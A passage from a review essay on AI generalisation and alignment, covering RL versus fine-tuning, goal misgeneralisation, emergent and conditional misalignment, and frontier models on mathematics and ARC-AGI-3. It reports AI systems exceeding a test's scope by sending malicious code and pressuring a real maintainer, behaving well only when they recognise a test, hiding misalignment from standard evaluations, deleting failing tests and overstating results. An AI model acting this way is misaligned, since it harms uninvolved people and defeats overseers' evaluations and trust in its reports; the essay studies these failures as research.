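This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that the base model lacked for practical purposes. However, the hardest problems were out of reach because of the length limit, and the pretrained model already knew every individual rule. Training taught it to combine them, which is compositional generalisation rather than the discovery of something wholly new. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw the same effect when Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, simplified logic circuits. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports something similar for problems that the same family of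 model had never solved. After a warm-up with partial credit, success stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100 per cent.

A simple calculation makes the two sides look less opposed. If a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a billion attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it will solve the problem 21 per cent of the time. One could say that training only sharpened existing abilities, since the base model could already do each step, but the base model would not have solved the whole problem in any realistic number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues along these lines that practice on solvable sub-tasks creates new abilities.

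The training problems determine how far such combinations extend. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69 per cent with this training and 40 per cent with ordinary problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78 and 58 per cent, so the small model trained on pairs beat the large one trained on ordinary problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as (3 + 5) × 7 = 56. Trained models handled more numbers than they had practised on and new arrangements of the brackets, though some lopsided arrangements remained difficult.

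The results in *OMEGA* (2025) were less encouraging. Models became good at separate mathematical skills but often failed to combine them, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. A theoretical paper, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026), may explain the difference. It proves that a model can learn a combination efficiently from final answers if correct intermediate steps give a clear advantage. Otherwise training may settle on the wrong combination. In some cases, which happens depends on the quality of the base model.

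The gain from reinforcement learning can also depend on the pretraining data. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at many points along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised success on school mathematics from about 2 to 18 per cent, although some runs failed. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the pretraining data substantially increased the gain from reinforcement learning. Making the model four times larger raised its scores but hardly changed the gain.

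Bansal and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model improved both pass@1 and pass@32, while the same training after supervised fine-tuning improved only pass@1. They suggest that fine-tuning narrows a model. Fine-tuning can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues skipped it in their mathematics tests and still saw the base models catch up with the trained ones. Yue and colleagues also allowed far more than 32 attempts, and on many of their tests the trained model would still have been ahead at 32.

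### Learning from examples or from rewards

The title of Chu and colleagues' paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became a slogan (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). They trained an 11-billion-parameter image-and-text model on two tasks, then tested it on altered versions. In a card game, the model had to make 24 out of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings were all worth 10 in training, but 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "northeast", then had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Further tests changed the colour of the cards or moved the route from New York to other cities.

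| What changed | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards shown as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words, text only | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words, with pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

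The rows on direction words give the share of correct steps. With the same amount of computation, fine-tuning made the model worse in every test and reinforcement learning made it better. The fall after fine-tuning from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent looks more like the model still answering "northeast" when the rules no longer allow it than like a loss of the ability to work out directions.

The experiment doesn't fully support the slogan. Reinforcement learning started from a model that had already had some fine-tuning. Without that fine-tuning, every run failed because the base model rambled and the trainer couldn't extract an answer to reward. Much of the benefit also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. The score on changed card values improved by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one round.

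The fine-tuning may also have been poor. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the examples contained no long chains of reasoning. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin and Zhang (2025) varied the wording of the instructions during fine-tuning, and the model could then handle new instructions. Adding written reasoning steps to the examples also improved its performance on harder tasks, such as games with five cards. With both changes, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests. These results are compatible with the theoretical analysis in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), which finds that, in a simplified model, fine-tuning generalises to methods that its examples cover well.

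Fine-tuning leads a model to memorise when the training examples are too alike. In the small experiments with colours and shapes, adding variety likewise helped, but adding more examples of the same kind did not. Reinforcement learning may have an advantage partly because the model generates varied examples of its own during training.

### What post-training takes away

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF did better on unfamiliar inputs than fine-tuned models did, but gave less varied answers. Chu and colleagues' results agree with the first finding and Lin and Zhang's limit it, though both test it only indirectly because they used checkable tasks rather than human preferences. Later evidence has largely supported the second finding, and the falling pass@k scores show that the loss of variety affects ability as well as style.

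Less variety is often desirable. A mathematics problem, for example, has one right answer, and a good model should reach it consistently. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ProRL training raised average accuracy from 54.5 to 65.4 per cent, while the entropy of the final answers, a measure of how spread out they are, fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The model became slightly less certain about each token, so its writing varied more even though it reached fewer different answers. But less variety can also do damage that added randomness doesn't undo. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's randomness to match the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts.

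In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on mathematics lowered scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Within a subject, however, fine-tuning can better preserve the range of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model with each method on the same mathematical data. On one benchmark, the reinforcement learning model scored 41 per cent on the first attempt and the fine-tuned model 36, but after 256 attempts they had reached 55 and 67 per cent respectively. The base model, with neither kind of training, reached 63 per cent after 256 attempts.

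### Whether base models refute the claim about alignment

Abdulsalam and colleagues' pretrained model is a counterexample to the strict claim that generalisation requires alignment. Nobody had trained it on human preferences or rewarded it for anything, and its training data contained only random chains of steps with no goal. Even so, within 64 attempts it solved half of the easiest held-out problems, which required it to reach a particular letter. This is the cleanest test of the claim because the researchers knew everything the model had trained on.

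Base models trained on the web give weaker evidence. The model that solved 23 of the 2024 AIME problems may have had them in its pretraining data. Developers such as Bansal and colleagues also mix instructions and answers into pretraining now, so a base model may already have had a little of what post-training provides.

A defender of the claim could object that one success in 64 attempts is luck, and that true generalisation has to be dependable. By that reasonable standard, post-training often makes the difference between failure and success. But Abdulsalam and colleagues made their model dependable by rewarding it for ending at the right letter, without using human preferences or trying to instil good intentions. Most of the gains in mathematics and programming also came from training without either of these. These results support the narrower claim that a model usually needs some training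 beyond pretraining to solve unfamiliar problems reliably, but not the claim that it has to be aligned with what people want.

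## Whether intended behaviour carries over to new situations

A model can reliably solve an unfamiliar problem and still do something its developers never wanted. The claim about alignment can therefore also mean that a model truly generalises only if its intended goals carry over to new settings along with its skills. On that reading, alignment is necessary by definition, but experiments can still test whether a model that behaves as intended in training keeps doing so in new situations as readily as it keeps its skills.

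### The agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on many computer-generated levels and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. In the test they put it in random places. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

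Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correctly specified for reaching the coin, not for running to the right. But both behaviours earned the same reward in every training level, and running to the right was probably easier to learn.

The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot the critic valued most. The actor and critic had trained together on the same reward but learned different wrong goals.

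Telling a wrong goal from plain incompetence takes some care. Langosco and colleagues say that an agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Here τ is the path the agent took. The left side is the average probability of that path among agents pursuing various possible goals, and the right side is its average probability among fixed rules that have no goal. They calculated both for a small grid world. The probability of being goal-directed was 99.99 per cent for an agent that went to the goal's old position and 7 per cent for one that got stuck after its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

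Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning. One of their examples involves no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each sample, the model asked the user for two unknown values and then gave the answer. When the user asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" It could do the sum, but every example had included a question to the user.

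A competent agent with the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses.

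### Why skills might carry over better than aims

Some alignment researchers think skills generally carry over to new situations more readily than aims. Part of their argument is that almost any training task, even a badly designed one, rewards skill. For example, a model needs skill to find a loophole in a programming exercise, but the loophole also rewards an aim nobody intended.

The other part is that feedback from the world can expose an agent's false beliefs without exposing its wrong aims. Suppose a coding agent comes out of training with two faults. It believes a function sorts numbers from smallest to largest, when it does the opposite, and it aims to make the tests pass rather than to make the program work. The first fault shows up when the agent runs the program, and correcting it helps the agent with whatever it is trying to do. The second may lead it to delete a failing test.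 The tests then pass, so by the agent's own standard nothing has gone wrong. Langosco and colleagues make a similar comparison with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about things like food and love.

This argument seems right about where the feedback comes from, but it doesn't follow that aims will usually fail. If a model's aim is to do what its user wants, a mistake about the user's wishes is a mistaken belief, and the model has a reason to correct it by asking. Developers would still have to instil that aim properly. This may be easier because a language model learns a great deal about human values from its pretraining text.

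CoinRun is also weaker evidence for the argument than it looks, because the training levels varied a lot in layout but never in where the coin was. The agent therefore had broad practice at navigating levels but none at telling the coin from the end of the level. If the coin's position had varied and the layout had stayed fixed, the agent's navigation would probably have failed to generalise instead.

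### Training on more kinds of decision

If narrow training causes the problem, developers can make the training more varied. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test, and randomising more levels improved it further.

Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. One agent trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps had experienced playing without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on games of 200 steps.

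A little variety in training is not always enough for the intended behaviour to carry over. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

For language models, broader training could include decisions about whether to evade human control or exceed the limits of a task, both in conversations and in long pieces of work. But it is hard to know what to vary. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, and the training data fit either goal.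 Invented high-stakes decisions may also look invented, and a model could then learn to behave well only when it recognises a test.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Aims and habits can also spread much further than anyone intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws and not warn the user about them. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

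According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the request gave an educational reason for it. The second result suggests that the models learned from what the answers implied about the assistant's intentions, not only from the flaws in the code.

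Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The misalignment appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had almost finished learning the coding task. Stopping early removed it and kept 93 per cent of the task performance on average. With medical data, early stopping prevented a broader spread of untruthfulness in 67 per cent of cases. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four models it tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters.

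Size may explain some of the difference. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, larger models were more susceptible, and the correlation between size and susceptibility reached 0.90 with medical data. Larger models may be better at inferring general traits from narrow examples, including unwanted ones. The sample was only twelve models, but the result does not support the idea that scale alone will make aims generalise correctly.

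What a model learned before narrow fine-tuning also seems to matter. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the resulting misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

Adding good examples can hide the problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with helpful, harmless conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture. They then asked the same general questions in two ways, once normally and once with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the coding data. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

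| Model | Insecure code in training data | Asked normally | Asked for a Python string |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

An evaluator who asked only the standard questions would have passed all four. Even after later training on 10,000 good examples, models could still look aligned on those questions but misbehave when the prompt contained cues from the coding data.

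The cue can also be non-technical. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

Dubiński and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which changes what the bad examples mean by adding a training prompt that presents the behaviour as acceptable. This prevented misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but prompts similar in form to the training prompt could still bring it out, even when they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning. They describe their set-up as small and artificial, and note that all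 these remedies still reduce the overall rate of misbehaviour.

Both the good and the bad behaviour spread beyond the training examples, which doesn't fit the simple view that skills generalise and aims do not. The good behaviour extended to ordinary conversation, and the bad behaviour returned when the prompt resembled the bad training data. The Tülu models that dropped a customary opening whenever a request contained a certain phrase had a harmless version of the same fault.

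### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test gave the model internet access and left out the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

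Mythos 5 had stated during the test that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it believed this, the attack might have resulted from a factual mistake rather than a failure of alignment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by replaying the situation with simulated responses, so that nothing the model did could reach the internet.

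On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of its earlier progress. Järviniemi and colleagues edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then either asked the model directly about the situation or let it continue. With about four edits, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but when left to continue, it attacked in every run even with 16 edits. It usually stopped only when they also added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of those 25 runs.

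The model could therefore work out that the attack was wrong when asked, but it did not act on that judgement during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not check this without details of how Anthropic trained the model. Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people.

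Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The clearly invalid arguments the researchers found all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave more such arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability is not a good explanation.

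This complicates the argument that experience corrects a model's mistaken beliefs but not its mistaken aims. The model's false belief that the target was simulated did not hinder the attack, so nothing in the task exposed the error. If Järviniemi and colleagues are right to call this motivated reasoning, a strong drive to complete tasks can distort a model's beliefs as well as its actions.

They also tested eight models in 100 other simulated security challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason it gave in the runs where it held back:

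| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
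| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, which could mean their intended behaviour carries over more reliably. But they were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test, whereas Mythos 5 considered this in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

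The scores of OpenAI's models instead rose, from 0 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's score is not good evidence of better aims, because it stopped mainly due to practical obstacles. Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Even so, its attacks were outside the task it had been given.

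### Skill without the intended aim

A model can generalise capably to new situations without its behaviour staying aligned, which bears mainly on the claim that generalisation requires alignment. If generalisation means skill, the CoinRun agent is a counterexample to that claim, because it handled new levels well while pursuing the wrong goal. Mythos 5 is a less clear counterexample because it had gone through alignment training, so it can't show that a model would become equally capable without any. It does show that a model can act skilfully in an unusual situation while being misaligned.

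All of this is compatible with a definition of "true" generalisation that includes intended goals. But alignment then has to mean more than good behaviour in training or on standard tests, since several of these models behaved well there and still failed elsewhere. Joint training isn't enough by itself either. Langosco and colleagues trained the whole CoinRun agent on the correct reward, and it still ran past the coin.

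## How frontier models do on new problems

Believers in scale base much of their case on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. By late 2026 these models were solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, a kind of novelty that toy worlds can't provide. But outsiders know much less about how developers trained these models than about how researchers trained the small networks in controlled experiments.

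### Doubts about scale

Before leaving Meta in 2025, chief AI scientist Yann LeCun argued that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling, and said in November 2025 that it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes both remarks but concedes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

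LeCun objects to the kind of model being scaled. He wants one system that predicts a compressed description of what will happen, rather than every word or pixel, and another that acts and learns from the consequences. Sutskever's remark is milder, since he still wants large computers. Neither of them names joint training or alignment as what is missing, so their remarks support only the first part of the full claim.

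Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, argues in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that the first language models became broad by training on the public web, and that progress became piecemeal once developers had used up most of that text. To make a model good at a particular programming language or a niche in finance, developers find or generate data on it, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments, called "gyms", where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. Ng points out that people generalise more widely after reading far less. He still expects rapid progress, partly because the piecemeal work is effective.

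If he is right, models can handle a broad range of tasks partly because developers keep turning new tasks into familiar ones, much as Reed and colleagues recommended. Supporters of scaling can see this as the method working as intended, and sceptics as proof that the models don't generalise. Settling the disagreement requires tasks that nobody could have practised.

### Problems with no answer to copy

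Open problems in mathematics come close to being new to a model, because no training set contains a solution that nobody has found. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63 per cent of the problems and settle special cases of another 27 per cent. Complete computer-checked proofs accompanied 42 per cent.

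OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them and fully solved about 6 per cent, which are very high rates for major open problems. Knowing the total number attempted also makes these results more informative than OpenAI's earlier release. In August the company had published ten solutions that cost under $2,000 each, but Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that it did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on and failed to solve.

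One of the October results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the important zeros of a certain function, which lie in a strip between 0 and 1, are all on the centre line at ½. The model proved that none of these zeros lie beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, that none lie below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a sliver that narrows farther up the strip. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the whole hypothesis.

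djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, puts these results in proportion. The post ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four.

In the same count, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in OpenAI's October release, 78 out of 372. The share matters because a program can sometimes refute a conjecture by trying many candidates until one breaks it, with little understanding of why, while proving a general statement usually takes an argument that covers infinitely many cases. Since most of the AI results weren't counterexamples, brute search for them doesn't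 explain AI's record on these problems.

### New ideas or old ones recombined

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher whose company combines language models with symbolic reasoning, doubts that language models alone can invent anything truly new. Transformer quotes him comparing a model to a very dense net that gets denser with more data and parameters but always has some small holes.

The mathematical results give him a little support. The paper on the Riemann strip introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but its stated main contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his own favourite tricks in two of the solutions. The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer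 had used it in work on curvature, and the model used it on two problems he thought could hardly be further apart.

That is recombination, but Sauer also called the solutions "deeply creative", and he has a point. The model had to notice that a technique from one specialised literature would help on a problem where nobody had tried it, then carry the argument through without a mistake. This is a very demanding kind of compositional generalisation, much harder than pairing a known colour with a known shape.

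Other results took unexpected routes. Mathematicians had long wondered whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The question stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions using a suitable kind of formula. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's 62-page proof does not need such a definition. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects mathematicians who understand the "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers to do many new things with them.

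Whether any of this is out-of-distribution generalisation depends on what counts as an element. If the elements are individual theorems and techniques, some of the proofs contain new ones. If they are the basic steps of logic, then every proof ever written is a recombination, and no human mathematician meets Cao's standard either. Walid Saba predicted that neural networks would never reason at a high level. These proofs require high-level reasoning, so they are much stronger evidence against his prediction than against Cao's doubt.

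A problem listed as open may not be new, because the list records only what its keeper knows. Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some of the Erdős problems (questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős) had been solved years before their listing changed. A model that had read a forgotten solution could seem to have devised it. This can't explain the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians would hardly have overlooked a proof, but it matters for obscure questions.

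Whether an answer is already in the literature matters even more outside mathematics. Cao's company reported that its system had proposed an unexpected design for a strong, light, flexible sheet, layered like a butterfly's wing. Transformer gave the same request to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, which produced something similar. Scientists had been publishing on such structures for decades, so neither system necessarily invented anything.

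### What OpenAI disclosed about the model

OpenAI released more information than usual about how it ran the model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. The company also published statistics on the problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

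Liao and colleagues expect teams of specialised agents to do better on hard and varied problems. Yet a single agent produced most of these proofs, across many areas of mathematics, so these evidently did not need a team. The agent may have used tools, such as a program for running code, and the Riemann result did not come from the standard procedure.

OpenAI disclosed much less about training, and its announcement omits the model's size, its data and the tasks it practised in post-training. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at the company, did comment on an earlier result, an OpenAI model's solution to an eighty-year-old puzzle. He told The Washington Post that the solution came from a general model that nobody had fine-tuned for mathematics. This suggests that developers didn't need to build a model specialised in mathematics. The model may still have practised mathematics, because developers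 commonly include problems with checkable answers when they train general models.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests, devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, use puzzles that are easy for people but meant to be new to any machine. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games. An agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules, the objects or the goal. It has to work these out by playing, then win.

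The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number first-time human players take. An agent that finishes every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline scores 100 per cent. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, keeps some of the games hidden so nobody can memorise them.

When the test appeared in March 2026, frontier models could do almost nothing with it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By December the picture had changed completely:

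| Model | Reported in | Standard software | Software that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The two columns differ in what the model retains between moves. With the standard software, it keeps only the notes it writes. With the other software, its earlier reasoning stays available, and the software condenses the record when it grows too long. At medium effort, this change alone raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 38.6 to 98.4 per cent.

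*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning between moves. Its weights had not changed, so the earlier failure was largely due to a lack of memory.

More elaborate software can raise the scores of even weaker models. NVIDIA (2026) reports raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent by placing it inside an agent system. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent this way on the public games, where its verified score had been 13 per cent. However, anyone designing such software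 can study the public games, and this system also replayed games that had gone badly and kept the better score.

These gains fit the case for composition quite well, since a program that stores and tests rules is a separate part that nobody trained together with the network. But the model wrote the program, and newer models work without one. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

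In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says this vindicates his nearly decade-long argument that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He is partly right. The model uses explicit symbols, but it produces them itself, whereas Saba thought that a neural network could not acquire such symbols by training on more data. Marcus adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is.

A network can solve some new puzzles without great size or broad knowledge. On the public leaderboard for the older ARC-AGI-2, which uses still pictures, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7 per cent. The system in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), built on a model more than two thousand times larger (176 billion parameters), scored 87.2 per cent on the same leaderboard.

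### Paid work and research

Frontier models are much less reliable at other kinds of new task. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

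The rise is very large, and it supports the expectation that newer models will keep improving. Yet Astra, which plays unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people, fell short of a professional on about four projects in five. This may not be a failure to generalise, because a freelance project has many stages and one corrupted file or misread request can spoil the result. But it shows that a near-perfect score on one kind of unfamiliar problem is a poor guide to performance on another.

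Epoch AI, a research group, ran a narrower test in October 2026. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. The test covered only one task and two models, neither of them the latest, so it does not establish a limit on what models can do.

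One likely reason a model that proves famous theorems does so badly here is that useful feedback is harder to get. A proof checker can check a step within minutes, and developers can generate unlimited practice problems. A training method, however, may look good in a small experiment and fail in a larger one, and each attempt costs money. Marcus likewise expects recent models to do best where a computer can verify the answer. If so, success is tied to practice and feedback at least as closely as to size, which is close to what Ng argued.

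### Old problems in new words

Rewording a familiar problem is an easy way to test whether a model understands it or has memorised it. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with school mathematics. In one of their problems, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the size of the fruit is irrelevant. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Adding irrelevant remarks like this one lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent, and changing only the numbers also lowered it somewhat.

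Those models are now several generations old, and some of the weaknesses that critics mocked have largely gone. djbinder recalls that frontier models once could not multiply numbers consistently. More recently, a model that Willison tested got 167 of 169 arithmetic problems right, writing out its working and correcting itself as it went.

This is good evidence about arithmetic but only indirect evidence about distraction, since a model could multiply perfectly and still subtract the small kiwis. ARC-AGI-3 tests distraction more directly, because its games contain no familiar wording and the player has to work out what matters. A direct test would compare current models' scores on the original and altered versions of the same problems. High accuracy on the originals alone would not show generalisation, because those problems have been on the web for years and models may have trained on them.

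### Contamination without copying

Training data can be contaminated with a test's answers, but this is easy to prevent by using hidden games or unsolved problems. A subtler form of contamination is harder to rule out. A developer can build thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 without seeing a hidden one. For a model trained on them, the hidden games would be new examples of a familiar kind, and solving them would show in-distribution generalisation, or at most compositional generalisation.

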